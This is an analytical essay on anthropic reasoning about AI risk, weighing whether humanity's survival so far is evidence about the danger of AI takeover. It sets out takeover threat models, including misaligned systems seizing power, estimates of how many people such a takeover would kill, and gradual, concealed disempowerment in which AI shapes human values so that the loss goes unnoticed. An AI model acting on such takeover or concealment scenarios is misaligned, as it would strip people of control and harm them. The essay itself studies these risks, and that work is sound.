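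Suppose the first seven tosses all land 0. A player who thinks her survival tells her nothing still gives the fair coin a probability of 1/2, so she says there is a 25% chance that the next toss will land 1. But a fair coin had only a 1 in 128 chance of landing 0 seven times, so by ordinary Bayesian reasoning the probability that the coin is fair has dropped to 1 in 129, and the chance of a 1 on the next toss is 1 in 258. Before the game starts, a plan to state 1 in 258 at this point can be expected to earn the friend about $30 more than a plan to state 25%.

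More generally, suppose that whenever the player would have died, she instead continues to exist but can do nothing, and that every outcome is worth as much to her as before. Her choices have the same effects in both versions of the game, so the best plan is the same. In the second version she never stops existing, so there is no selection effect to correct for.

Only someone who exists before the danger can make such a plan. A person born after the Cold War could not have decided in advance how to interpret the absence of a nuclear war, so the argument is weaker in that case. It is stronger for AI, because most adults alive today were born before any AI system could have killed everyone.

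### The Cold War under SSA

In *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too*, Jessica Taylor reports finding that SSA does not support the shadow in a universe with only one inhabited planet. She had expected that it would, and SSA does seem to fit naturally with the case for a correction.

Taylor's example is the Cold War. The latent danger of nuclear war is either high or low. If it is high, a cold war would have a 99% chance of killing everyone, and if it is low, a 10% chance. A cold war either happens or does not, and the four combinations are equally likely. One billion people live before the time of the possible cold war, and another billion live after it unless humanity dies out.

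Now someone learns that a cold war happened and that they live after it. Only two kinds of history fit. Either the danger was high and people survived, which has a probability of 1/4 × 1%, or the danger was low and people survived, which has a probability of 1/4 × 90%. Half of all people live after the war in both, so SSA leaves the ratio at 90 to 1 in favour of low danger. The probability of high danger falls from 50% to 1.1%.

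Under SIA, the person starts with a 43.6% probability of high danger, because dangerous worlds contain fewer people on average, and also ends at 90 to 1. The two rules give different answers only when the histories that fit the evidence have different populations, and here both histories have two billion people.

Taylor also relays Michael Vassar's point that a nuclear war would probably leave survivors, who would rebuild. If the danger were high and the later population large enough, most people would live after the first nuclear war and could find traces of mass death. So even someone who concluded that the danger was high should expect to find a nuclear war in the past.

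In the discussion of *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too*, a commenter described how the anthropic shadow could return. In an example with 100 inhabited planets, 99 die out if the danger is high and 10 if it is low. The proportion of people who live after the cold war is 1 in 101 if the danger is high and 90 in 190 if it is low, so under SSA, living after the cold war favours low danger by about 48 to 1, somewhat less than before. If the reference class includes only people who live after the invention of nuclear weapons, there is no update under SSA. Taylor thought this was an odd choice, partly because a reference class that depends on one's place in time also defeats the doomsday argument, which SSA is supposed to support.

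Lukas Finnveden gave a smaller example in an online discussion of Thomas's paper. There are two planets, and the risk of catastrophe between two periods is equally likely to be 1/2 or 1/10. A person alive in the second period should lower the probability of the higher risk from 50% to 35.7% under SIA, but only to 38.5% under SSA. Finnveden added that the two rules would also give different answers for someone in Jill's position, who could have seen the catastrophe. The small difference comes from the total number of observers.

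### Summoned heroes, hidden conditions and roulette

One objection uses a fantasy story in which a council summons a hero to fight an enemy called the Dust. The hero learns that the world has already survived 1,079 attacks. But if the Dust attacks many worlds, and only councils in surviving worlds can summon a hero, then every hero will arrive in a world that has survived all its attacks so far. The hero may therefore learn little from the record, while a council member who lived through the attacks learns a great deal.

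The usual reply is that the hero should ask which kind of world is most common among the survivors. If each attack has a 1/2 chance of destroying an undefended world, about one in 10^325 undefended worlds survives 1,079 attacks. Even if worlds with a real defence are extremely rare at first, they will make up nearly all the survivors. This reply assumes that both kinds of world exist. If every world is undefended and there are enough of them, some hero will still find such a record, and the dispute is again about how to count observers. People who lived through the arrival of capable AI systems are more like the council member than the hero.

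In the discussion of Thomas's paper, Scott Alexander raised a similar objection about Earth. He asked how the view fits with the standard explanation of why we live on a hospitable planet when most planets are inhospitable. Another participant answered that Earth's long record shows that Earth is hospitable, but not that planets in general are. By the same reasoning, our survival is evidence about the danger that AI has posed here, but it may be very weak evidence about how other civilizations have fared.

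Some catastrophes require several things to go wrong at once. Suppose a player dies only if two coins both land 1. If each coin has sometimes landed 1, but never on the same toss as the other, a long run of survival is compatible with a 1 in 4 chance of death on the next toss. The chance does not depend on the outcome being death, though the case looks like an anthropic shadow. If two 1s revealed a diamond instead of killing the player, someone who had never found a diamond would calculate the same chance.

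The case becomes more like AI if one coin is hidden. The player thinks the hidden coin is equally likely to be fair or to always land 0. When the visible coin lands 0, survival is certain, so it is no evidence about the hidden coin. When the visible coin lands 1, survival means the hidden coin landed 0, which halves the odds that it is fair. In this analogy, the visible coin stands for whether AI systems are capable of a takeover, and the hidden coin for whether they would attempt one. Surviving a year is therefore evidence about whether they would attempt a takeover only if they were capable of one that year.

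Other cases involve suspicious runs of luck. If a particle collider kept breaking down just before it was switched on, people who feared it might suspect that anyone was still alive only in the worlds where it failed. A commenter on Taylor's post thought that enough unrelated failures could justify taking such ideas seriously. Others replied that the failures would mainly be evidence that something was preventing the catastrophe. That would be a reason to expect more failures and to worry less about the next attempt. AI developers routinely train and release new models, so there is no comparable run of breakdowns to explain.

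The last objection is that only survivors can use the information that they survived. A player facing two rounds of Russian roulette can use the result of the first round only if she survives it, so perhaps she should treat her survival as given. But suppose she picked at random between a gun that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000. If she learned nothing from surviving the first round, she should be willing to switch guns before the second for a trivial reward. Players who plan to keep the same gun have about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, while those who plan to switch have about a 0.1% chance, because they will have to use the dangerous gun in one of the rounds.

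Will Howard raised a subtler version in the discussion of Thomas's paper. A player repeatedly draws balls from a jar, replacing each one, and dies if a ball is red. After many draws, the player must choose between one more draw and a fixed 10% chance of death. Everyone who gets this far has seen no red balls, so a player who counts survival as evidence will choose to draw again, whatever is in the jar. This seems to show that the method is biased.

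To see why it is not, suppose 1,000 players each draw 20 times. Half have jars with 1% red balls, and half have jars with 20%. About 409 of the first group survive, but only about 6 of the second. Another draw would kill 1.3% of the survivors on average, so they are right to prefer it to the fixed 10% risk, even though the six with 20% jars are misled. Howard withdrew the objection after simulating the game.

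People still have to weigh survival against what they already know. Someone who has seen a coin land heads thirty times in a row, but has checked that it has a tails side, may still doubt that it is biased enough to make tails very unlikely. Similarly, someone with strong independent reasons to think AI is dangerous may remain worried after several uneventful years without assuming any observation selection effect.

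## The case that human survivors keep the record open

A person could accept the anthropic shadow for disasters that kill everyone and still deny that it applies to most AI catastrophes. Ćirković and colleagues' argument concerns catastrophes that leave no observers. Thomas, who rejects their conclusion, also defines the shadow by events that permanently end life on Earth. An AI takeover that left billions of people alive but powerless fits neither description. Those people could report what had happened, so the absence of such reports today would be ordinary evidence that no takeover has occurred.

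People have made this argument about nuclear weapons. The forum post *How good is humanity at coordination?* describes a dispute between those reassured by the absence of nuclear attacks since 1945 and those more impressed by the near misses. One commenter suspected a selection effect, since people who died in a nuclear war could not take part in the discussion. Another replied that no human-made danger had killed even 10% of humanity. (The Second World War came closest, at about 2% by one commenter's figure.) With nuclear and biological weapons, a disaster on that scale had always seemed far more likely than one that killed 90% or more. Nearly everyone would have survived the smaller disaster, so its absence needs hardly any correction for the selection effect. Its absence is also evidence against the larger disaster, if the same kinds of carelessness lead to both.

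Survivors can also find evidence for pessimism in the record. The post's author would have said in 1945 that there was a 30% chance nobody would use nuclear weapons again. If an optimist would have said 95%, the outcome favours the optimist by about three to one. But the author would also have given a 30% chance to various reckless acts that did take place, such as building a doomsday machine, and suspects that optimists would have given them only 5%. Each of those acts favours the pessimist by six to one.

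To apply this reasoning to AI, we need to know whether people would survive a loss of control and whether the survivors would realize it had happened.

### Losing control without dying

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues argue that people have influence over society because society needs them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. A government that could get its revenue and its army from machines would have less reason to give citizens a say. David Duvenaud, a co-author, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that he thinks democracy spread because countries that educated and empowered their citizens built stronger economies and armies. He also said that "life can only get so bad when you're needed."

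Culture has depended on people in a similar way. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, highlights that cultures have had to keep their members productive, and therefore alive. Customs that ruined a workforce tended to disappear along with it. Once machines do the work, harmful customs no longer disappear for that reason.

Later work traces how the losses might reinforce each other. *Memetic Capture* (2026) places the start of the process in culture, because that is where people form the values they use to govern everything else. If AI systems distort those values, the distortion affects politics, then economic regulation, then how fast society adopts AI, which distorts culture further. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) imagines a government around 2049 that still holds elections. Representatives still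 vote, but they approve what algorithms recommend, so power lies with the algorithms.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests that before people compete with independent machines, they will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If such teams outperform people working alone but their output no longer expresses human values, important work could gradually depart from those values while humans are still nominally doing it.

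None of these paths requires an AI system to seek power, and humans could also take power from one another. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales mentions a small group using AI to disempower everyone else, and a world that grows too complex for people to steer. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists takeover by whoever controls superintelligent AI as a separate danger from takeover by the AI itself.

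*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats permanent disempowerment as a separate outcome from extinction and civilizational collapse. Disempowerment need not begin with a disaster, and people could remain healthy and prosperous throughout. The paper counts handing decisions to machines as permanent disempowerment only if people have also lost every realistic means of taking those decisions back.

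Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse, and that they describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He thinks people would interpret what was happening, organize, and resist. Resistance might prevent disempowerment, or it might turn a quiet process into a violent one with many deaths. It would also make the process much easier to notice.

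Kulveit and colleagues warn that gradual disempowerment could eventually end in extinction, because people need resources that a machine economy might put to other uses. But those deaths would come late in the process, so if people had already lost control by 2026, most of them would probably still be alive that year.

### How many people a takeover would kill

A sudden seizure of power could be far deadlier. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the Redwood Research notes on fatalities, guesses that a takeover by misaligned AI systems would kill about 50% of living people on average, with a 25% chance of killing everyone. Misaligned here means that the systems act flagrantly against their developers' intentions.

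The largest part of Greenblatt's estimate comes from industrial expansion. AI systems with complete control might build until Earth could no longer support people, for instance by boiling the oceans. But he thinks that to spare humans, the systems would probably have to delay the expansion by less than a month and give up less than a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach, so even a slight wish to keep humans alive might be enough. He puts the chance of such a wish at about 85%. It might survive from training, or the systems might expect other powerful beings, such as aliens, to reward them for sparing humans.

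He then allows a 20% chance that a slight wish would not be enough, because the systems might be impatient, be racing against rival systems, or never get round to acting on it. That leaves roughly a 70% chance that people survive the expansion because of a slight wish alone. After allowing for stronger concern, and for AI systems that do not want to expand quickly, he estimates a 25% chance that expansion kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

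Seizing power would itself kill people, probably more of them if the AI system is weak, although a system might also spare people to keep human allies for a time. If industrial expansion does not cause extinction, Greenblatt expects the seizure to kill about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of killing everyone. He adds a 4% chance of extinction from AI systems that actively want humans dead. Including extinction from industrial expansion, the total chance of extinction is about 25%. In the other 75% of cases, about 35% of people die, so the average death toll across all cases is roughly half the population.

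One reader of the notes accepted the structure of the argument but rejected the 85%. This reader put the chance that AI systems would care even a little about human survival at only 10–15%, and the chance that they would have learned such concern in training at just 1%, because developers who could instil it would probably have prevented the takeover. Greenblatt agrees that AI systems with no reason to spare humans would end up killing them all, so on this reader's estimate a takeover would normally end in extinction.

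In 2026 John Clark Levin replied to Greenblatt that outcomes would tend towards either very few deaths or nearly everyone dying. He thinks people facing death from industrial expansion would fight, and would either defeat the AI system early or give it a reason to exterminate them. Few struggles would therefore end with billions dead and billions alive. Defences also tend to hold until they fail all at once. Hospitals keep pandemic deaths low until they are overwhelmed, and an army can protect civilians from massacre only until it loses.

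Levin compares the outcomes to airliner accidents. Most accidents kill nobody, about half of the fatal ones kill everyone aboard, and few kill an intermediate share. He also doubts that a rogue AI system would calmly weigh what it would lose by sparing humans, because today's models tend to defy people when they hallucinate or slip into a malicious persona.

Levin gives a 29% chance to extinction or a tiny remnant living in zoo-like conditions, 8% to an AI system killing between 1% and 99% of people, and 63% to it killing fewer than 1%. Given a takeover, he expects about 89% of people to die. These figures are consistent if nearly all takeovers fall in the first two groups. A takeover would then have a 78% chance (29 in 37) of leaving at most a remnant.

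All of these numbers are guesses. Greenblatt describes his notes as low-effort, and Levin calls the subject highly speculative. The comparison with airliners may show that intermediate outcomes are rare but cannot show which extreme is more likely, because the physics of a crash is unrelated to the aims of an AI system. An older comment on the post *But why would the AI kill us?* put the chance that a takeover involves billions of deaths nearer to 50% than to 99%, so the disagreement has not narrowed much.

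Greenblatt's definitions also matter when using his figures to judge a selection effect. He counts extinction if a takeover causes the last human death within 300 years, so his 25% includes futures in which people would still be alive and able to notice long after the takeover. He also counts someone as dead if an AI system copies their brain into software against their will, though the copy could still remember the takeover.

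### From death tolls to a correction

Greenblatt and Levin both say that the disagreement should hardly affect what people do about AI, but it does affect the size of any selection effect. We can calculate how much with the formula that gave a factor of 5.5 for a volcano. Ćirković did not apply the formula to AI, so the calculation below extends the model and is not a published result. Let P be the chance that an AI takeover or disempowerment occurred in some past period, and Q the chance that people survived it.

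If P is 0.5 and Q is 0.9, then 950 of every 1,000 worlds like ours still have people in them, and 450 of those, or 47%, have the catastrophe in their past. The true chance of 50% is only about 1.06 times that frequency. Even *Against Anthropic Shadow*, which disputes the correction, agrees that the supposed bias grows as survival becomes less likely, so both sides can accept that any bias is small when Q is 0.9.

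The value 0.9 is only an illustration. The table shows what the estimates of fatalities would imply, again with P at 0.5. Q is first the chance that some humans survive and then the average share of people who survive.

| Assumption about the catastrophe | Q | Frequency survivors should expect | True chance divided by that frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| People survive nine times in ten | 0.9 | 47% | 1.06 |
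| Greenblatt's chance that some humans survive | 0.75 | 43% | 1.17 |
| Greenblatt's average share of survivors | 0.5 | 33% | 1.5 |
| Levin's average share of survivors | 0.11 | 9.9% | 5.0 |

Levin's figure restores nearly all of the original effect, but it covers only takeovers. If half of all AI catastrophes were takeovers as deadly as he expects, and half were gradual losses of control that 99% of people survived, Q would be 0.55 and the factor about 1.4.

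The rule for counting observers determines whether to count surviving worlds or surviving people. A commenter on *We live in the luckiest timeline* argued for counting people, since a world that loses part of its population loses the same share of its observers. The reply was that no nuclear incident of the Cold War could have killed more than a quarter of humanity. Even if we count people, losing a quarter of them gives a factor of only 1.17.

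The bias also returns if we count only people who would ask the question. In the discussion of *Nuclear war anthropics*, one participant guessed that after a nuclear war that killed a billion people, only a tenth as many people would be interested in observation selection, because universities would be ruined, the internet would be lost and survivors would be too busy staying alive. If Q were 0.1 for that reason, the factor would again be 5.5. People who had lost power to AI systems might have none of these problems, and they would have an unusually good reason to ask how it had happened.

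A participant in the same discussion described a family that has owned a sporting-goods shop in Washington for three generations. A nuclear war would probably have killed them, so the participant thought the long peace should reassure the family less than it reassures someone whose ancestors lived in New Zealand. Thomas would deny that the two should differ, because they can share all their evidence. But even someone who thinks they should differ should only slightly discount the record of survival as evidence about a form of disempowerment that kills hardly anyone, because almost everyone would remain to observe it.

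If Levin is right that AI catastrophes kill almost nobody or almost everybody, moderately deadly ones would be rare anyway, so their absence is weak evidence about the risk of catastrophe, even though people would have survived to record them. His account suggests looking instead for traces of struggles that people won, which a dangerous AI system should often leave if people usually fight back. Survivors could observe those traces without any selection effect.

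### Survivors who notice nothing

This argument assumes survivors would know what had happened to them, but after a slow loss of control they might not. Elections would continue, shops would be full, and most people might believe their governments were still in charge. The absence of complaints would then be poor evidence that humans had kept control.

If people lose control to AI without noticing, that is a failure of detection, not an observation selection effect. Suppose a medical scan finds only one tumour in five. A clear scan is weak evidence of health because the scan misses most tumours, not because patients with tumours are absent, and a better scan would find more of them. Bostrom defines a true observation selection effect as one that no better method can remove. People who have lost control could discover it by investigating more carefully, but people killed in a takeover could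 not.

The evidence can still be very weak. Let h be the chance that disempowerment has already happened, and d the chance that people would have recognized it by now if it had. Assume for now that there are no false alarms. The chance that disempowerment has happened and people have recognized it is hd, so the chance that they have noticed nothing is 1 − hd.

Suppose d is 0.2 and someone thinks h is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1. The chance of noticing nothing is 1 − 0.18 = 0.82 if h is 0.9, and 1 − 0.02 = 0.98 if h is 0.1. After years without any sign of trouble, their belief in the higher risk should fall only from 0.50 to 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.98), or about 0.46, even though everyone has survived. The table gives the result for other values of d.

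| Chance d of recognition | Nothing noticed, if h = 0.9 | Nothing noticed, if h = 0.1 | Belief in the high risk afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.37 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.91 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

How reliably survivors would detect disempowerment can affect the estimated risk far more than how they treat their own survival. Suppose that disempowerment also has a 10% chance of killing everyone, so that Q is again 0.9, and that d is still 0.2. Someone who counts their own survival as evidence then gives the high risk a probability of 0.43, while someone who treats survival as given, as defenders of the anthropic shadow do, gives it 0.46. If d rises to 0.9, these probabilities fall to 0.17 and 0.18. Settling their disagreement would change the probability by at most 0.03, while better detection would lower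 it by more than 0.25.

### What would make disempowerment recognizable

For a violent seizure of power, d should be close to 1. Even a bloodless seizure would be hard to miss if AI systems openly issued orders that governments could not refuse. Low values of d apply to gradual and concealed losses of control.

How noticeable the loss would be also depends on how far it reaches into daily life. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne distinguish a loss of control, in which AI systems hold political power but leave people considerable freedom in their private lives, from a loss of autonomy, in which people can no longer make meaningful choices. Nearly everyone would experience a loss of autonomy every day, but a loss of control might be visible only to those who tried to change a policy and found that they could not.

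The best test of whether people still have control over AI is probably to try to change something. Sienicki and Sienicki say that people who delegate heavily to AI may still keep effective rights of decision, the option to replace the systems, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. People can observe failures in each of these. A legislature could reject an algorithm's recommendation and see whether officials carried out the legislature's decision. A hospital or a ministry could switch off a system it relied on and see whether it could still do its work. A society that never tries these things could lose control without knowing it, because obeying a system looks the same as freely agreeing with it until someone disagrees.

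Even a failed attempt to regain control would not prove that the loss was permanent, because the claim that people will never regain it is a prediction. Since disempowerment is permanent by definition, survivors could establish only that they had lost control and that every attempt to regain it had so far failed.

Jedlička's argument gives a reason to expect a higher d. He notes that people act on their interpretation of events, so depositors who believe a bank is about to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Similarly, people who expected to lose control to AI might organize against it long before they lost control. He calls a social upheaval set off by the expectation of advanced AI a "social singularity". If he is right, quiet years are better evidence than they would be with a d of 0.2, because strikes and political conflict would have come before a loss of control.

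*Memetic Capture* suggests the opposite. If AI systems shape the culture in which people form their values, they also shape the standards people would use to judge whether they had lost anything. Someone who got their idea of good government largely from an AI system may sincerely report that the government serves them well. The value of d would then be lowest where disempowerment had gone furthest, and asking people whether they felt in control would not help much. Studies of behaviour, such as the one in *Who's in Charge?*, depend less on what people believe about themselves.

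False alarms weaken the evidence further. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a response to another writer's warning on the subject, questions whether civilization is still organized around human flourishing and suggests that the decline may have begun long before AI. People have made similar complaints about markets and bureaucracies. Some people therefore already report something like a loss of control, and the value of such reports as evidence depends on whether they would be more common if AI had taken control. If the probability that people would raise the alarm is 0.2 after a real loss of control and 0.1 without one, then hearing no alarm lowers belief in the high risk only from 0.50 to 0.48.

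## The case for counting AI minds as observers

A takeover that killed every human might leave billions of AI systems running. If those systems are observers, someone would still be there to notice the takeover, and the main reason to correct the evidence from survival so far disappears.

AI systems might count as observers because they could examine the past, for instance by working out from old records how humans had died. They could also reason about which observer they are. If copies of a system did not know which server they were each running on, they could reason about it as Bostrom's prisoners do about their cells, and this would help them bet correctly whether or not they felt anything.

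Singh, Rushikesh and colleagues (2025), in *The Universe Learning Itself*, define an observer as a system that keeps itself far from physical equilibrium, builds internal models of its surroundings and uses them to guide action. A system made of silicon could meet this definition, as could one made of nerve tissue. They add that if civilizations often build machines that outlast them, a randomly chosen observer in a large universe may be more likely to be artificial than biological.

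Some people think an observer must be conscious. Babic and Wilson argue that nobody can now establish whether systems built on statistical learning are conscious, and that this is unlikely to change soon. Someone who requires consciousness should therefore be unsure whether AI systems count as observers, and can't simply leave them out of the calculation.

To see how much it matters, suppose 100 civilizations have each just lived through a decade of dangerous AI. Each civilization that avoided a takeover has a billion people, and in the others AI systems have replaced everyone. The risk of takeover over the decade was either 1% or 50%. A human who at first thought these equally likely then learns that their own civilization avoided a takeover. The table gives the human's updated probabilities under SSA, counting only observers alive now.

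| Who counts | Share who are humans, if the risk was 1% | Share who are humans, if the risk was 50% | Belief in the 50% risk afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans only | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Humans and AIs, with one AI for each human killed | 99% | 50% | 34% |
| Humans and AIs, with 99 AIs for each human killed | 50% | 1% | 2% |

If only humans count as observers, survival so far is no evidence of safety, as defenders of the anthropic shadow say. If there is one AI for each dead human, the answer is the ordinary 34%. If there are 99 AIs for each dead human, survival is much stronger evidence of safety than it ordinarily would be, because nearly every observer in a dangerous universe would be an AI.

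This last effect requires many civilizations. If there is only one, no history that fits the evidence contains AI survivors, so their number does not affect the answer, which is 34%. SIA also gives 34% in every row, because it weights each hypothesis by the number of people with our evidence, and the machines do not have that evidence.

### The doomsday argument and the choice of class

When the same reasoning is extended to include observers who do not exist yet, it becomes the doomsday argument. According to *The Doomsday Argument*, the physicist Brandon Carter discovered the argument but did not publish it, and the philosopher John Leslie first set it out clearly in print in 1989.

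Suppose that either 200 billion or 200 trillion humans will ever live, and that ordinary evidence gives the smaller total a probability of only 5%. Someone then learns that they are roughly the 60 billionth human. Under SSA, that position is 1,000 times as likely if the smaller total is correct, so the probability of the smaller total rises from 5% to about 98%. In general, one rules out any total smaller than one's own position, divides the prior probability of each remaining total by that total, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

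SIA cancels the shift, because it first multiplies each prior probability by n.

Bostrom's *FAQ* on the doomsday argument defines doomsday as the time after which no more members of our reference class exist, so it need not be a disaster. If the class is narrow, humans might reach doomsday by turning into something more advanced, which Bostrom would welcome. If the class also includes those advanced beings, the argument implies that there will probably be few of them, which suggests that all intelligent life will go extinct.

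In 2010 Katja Grace drew out what this means for an AI explosion, in which AI systems escape human control and go on to remake much of the reachable universe. Under SSA, a reference class that includes AIs gives strong evidence against such an explosion. A class that leaves them out gives strong evidence for one. SSA weighs a possible world by the fraction of its observers whom one could be, as *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future* notes, and adding AIs to the class changes that fraction enormously. (Grace argues that SIA counts against an AI explosion too, because of the absence of visible alien civilizations.)

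In one hypothetical future, AI soon advances explosively, and the world produces 200 billion humans and 200 quadrillion AIs in all. In another, AI stalls, and the world produces 200 trillion humans and 200 billion AIs. These population figures are invented for illustration.

| Reference class | Members if AI explodes | Members if AI stalls | Which future our position favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans only | 200 billion | 200 trillion | Explosion, by 1,000 to 1 |
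| Humans and AIs | 200 quadrillion | 200 trillion | Stall, by about 1,000 to 1 |

Both rows use the same evidence and the same rule, but their odds differ by a factor of a million. That evidence is our early position, not the clean record discussed so far. We would be just as early if people had survived a dozen failed takeovers.

In the humans-only row, our position is evidence for futures with few humans, and so only for takeovers that kill people or keep their numbers small. If AI systems took control and 200 trillion people went on to live under them, our position would be as surprising as it is in the stalled future.

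Leslie did not think the definition of the reference class mattered much, partly because he thought people were unlikely to call machines "human" within the next few centuries. *The Doomsday Argument* replies that many researchers expected machines with human-level thought in the first half of this century. Leslie also proposed that people may pick the class to suit their question. Someone interested only in two-armed humans could count only those, and someone interested in descendants with godlike intelligence could include them.

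Bostrom objects that two reference classes can give incompatible answers to one question. He imagines someone convinced that the people who know who discovered the structure of DNA will die out exactly when humanity does. The doomsday argument gives one date if the class is all humans and another if it is only people with that knowledge. Whether AI will explode is also a single question. *Apocalypse Now?* (2016), which defends the doomsday argument, holds that using several reference classes is harmless as long as people select them without bias. For AI, however, it is hard to say which selection would be unbiased.

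*Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* treats the sensitivity as a reason to reject the whole argument. Our descendants might colonize the galaxy only after putting computers in their brains. The paper argues that it would be ridiculous for a judgement about whether such people are still human to change our estimate of how likely the colonization is.

### Pereira's argument against superintelligence

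Toby Pereira accepts the widest class, all conscious beings at all times, so he must first address the animals in it. Pruss (2017), in *An argument that insects are not conscious*, notes that there are at least about a billion insects for every human. If insects are conscious, a random conscious being would almost certainly be an insect, so our being human seems to be excellent evidence that insects are not conscious. Pruss doesn't think this is a good argument, but he also thinks that limiting the class to intelligent observers looks ad hoc.

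Pereira (2017), in *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, keeps insects in the count but gives them less weight than humans. To SSA and its version for observer-moments he adds a third rule, the Super-Strong Self-Sampling Assumption, which weights each moment by the amount of experience in it. He compares this to picking a random point on the Earth's surface, which is more likely to be in water than on land even though there are more countries than oceans. If an insect had a billionth of a human's experience, a billion insects together would count as much as one human. Pereira suggests that Φ, the measure of consciousness in Integrated Information Theory, might one day be used to measure these amounts of experience.

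His argument concerns AI++, the philosopher David Chalmers's term for a system at least as far beyond the smartest human in intelligence as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises.

According to premise 1, if people create one AI++, many more will follow, built by people or by AI systems. Pereira allows that there might be only one AI++ that keeps improving, but says it would account for just as much of the total experience. Even a modest number of AI++ systems would probably outlast humans and other animals.

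Premise 2 is that many AI++s would account for most conscious experience. The obvious objection is that they would not be conscious. Pereira considers John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written instructions. Searle concluded that a digital computer, which also just follows instructions, understands nothing. Pereira replies that single neurons understand nothing either, and that the understanding could belong to the whole system. He adds that Searle accepts the brain is a kind of machine, so people might build a conscious AI++ by copying biology.

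Premise 3 applies the new rule. If AI++s dominated, a random point of experience would almost certainly be in one of their minds. Ours is in a human mind, so AI++s probably do not dominate. Together with the other premises, this implies that people will probably not create any.

Pereira defends typicality across time with an example from Leslie. Three people receive emeralds in one century, and 5,000 others receive them several centuries later. Someone with an emerald who does not know the date should bet on the later century, since 5,000 of the 5,003 would win that bet. It would be a mistake to bet on the earlier century by reasoning that the 5,000 do not exist yet. But we do know our century. Pereira acknowledges this difference in *An Argument for the Non-Arbitrary Existence Hypothesis using Anthropic Reasoning* (2020), and it arguably allows people to leave other periods out of their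 reference class. He still prefers to make the class as inclusive as possible.

The conclusion is weaker for Earth because Pereira's claim is about all human-level species in this universe and any others, and ours could be an exception. He also doesn't identify a particular obstacle. People might destroy themselves before building AI++, or it might be much harder to build than they imagine. He does think the argument lowers the probability of human-level AI, just as learning that a road is under 100 miles long makes it less likely to be over 10.

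The weighting by size is the most doubtful part. Pereira introduces it because humans are not typical even on Earth without it, and he admits that nobody knows whether the weighting makes them typical. If the right measure gave humans a tiny share compared with fish and insects, we would already be atypical, and there would be little reason to expect a future that leaves us typical.

The argument is also very strong for one that uses no information about computers. Suppose there is one civilization, and AI++s, if built, would have all but a millionth of its total experience. By this argument, an engineer who was 99.9% sure that people would build them should lower that probability to about 0.1%.

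### The argument that future AIs will not be conscious

*The Anthropic Principle Tells Us That AGI Will Not Be Conscious*, a post on LessWrong, starts from the same surprise at being human but assumes that advanced AI arrives and people fail to control it. If conscious AIs then fill the future, any given observer should expect to be one of them. We are human, so perhaps the AIs will not be conscious in the relevant way.

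The post lists other possible answers. There might be many biological minds alongside the AIs, which could mean that people succeeded in controlling AI. AI experience might be concentrated in a few minds, which would be an answer if the number of minds matters more than their size. Or the reasoning might be wrong, and we might be an unlikely exception that had to occur somewhere. The post describes the argument as a musing and leans towards this last answer.

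A commenter tested the idea with numbers. In each of two possible universes, 10^11 humans live and build an AI that kills them. In one, the AI is conscious and spreads into 10^50 conscious entities. In the other, it is not conscious, so the humans are the only observers who ever exist. A human who knows all this asks which universe is real.

| Step | SSA | SIA |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of conscious AI to unconscious AI, before learning that one is human | 1 to 1 | 10^39 to 1 |
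| Likelihood of being human, if AI is conscious | 10^-39 | 10^-39 |
| Likelihood of being human, if AI is not conscious | 1 | 1 |
| Odds afterwards | 1 to 10^39 | 1 to 1 |

Someone using SSA becomes practically certain that the AI is not conscious, without examining any AI. Even if they started with odds of a billion to one in favour of conscious AI, they would end with odds of 10^30 to 1 against it. Someone using SIA would keep their original odds.

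The commenter called the SSA answer wildly overconfident because half of all humans who gave it would be wrong. That is true if both universes exist, but then SSA also gives even odds, because the humans in both universes belong to one large class and half of them live in each. Bostrom's *FAQ* likewise notes that the doomsday shift cancels if we know that both long-lived and short-lived civilizations exist. The two rules disagree only if just one universe is real, and then the humans who follow SSA are either all correct or all wrong.

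Another participant replied that if observers cannot be told apart beforehand, only one in 10^39 of them would be mistaken if they all expected to be AIs. But humans can tell the difference, and only they would use the argument to conclude that AIs are not conscious. If AIs are conscious, every human who draws that conclusion is mistaken.

These arguments all involve three statements that are hard to reconcile: the future will contain vast numbers of AIs, those AIs will be conscious, and we are typical of conscious beings. Each conclusion amounts to rejecting a different one.

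| Position | Many AIs? | Conscious AIs? | Are we typical? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira | No | Yes | Yes |
| The LessWrong argument | Yes | No | Yes |
| The answer its author prefers | Yes | Yes | No |

The last row is not a problem for someone who uses SIA. Our position is still unusual if there are many conscious AIs, but SIA already favours that hypothesis by the same factor, so the two effects cancel.

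Appeals to typicality can also support the view that other beings are conscious. In *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel and Pober argue that if aliens behaved in sophisticated ways but felt nothing, humans would be implausibly lucky to be conscious. They do not extend this argument to machines designed to imitate the signs of consciousness. Their argument concerns whether behaviour like ours usually comes with experience, while SSA concerns what share of all experience is ours. If there were many conscious aliens, humans would be ordinary in the first sense but unusual in the second.

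### Early humans and solipsists

One of the first million people could have used the doomsday argument to conclude, with 95% confidence, that no more than 20 million people would ever be born, but about 109 billion have been born so far. The LessWrong post similarly says that prehistoric people would have judged modern civilization unlikely.

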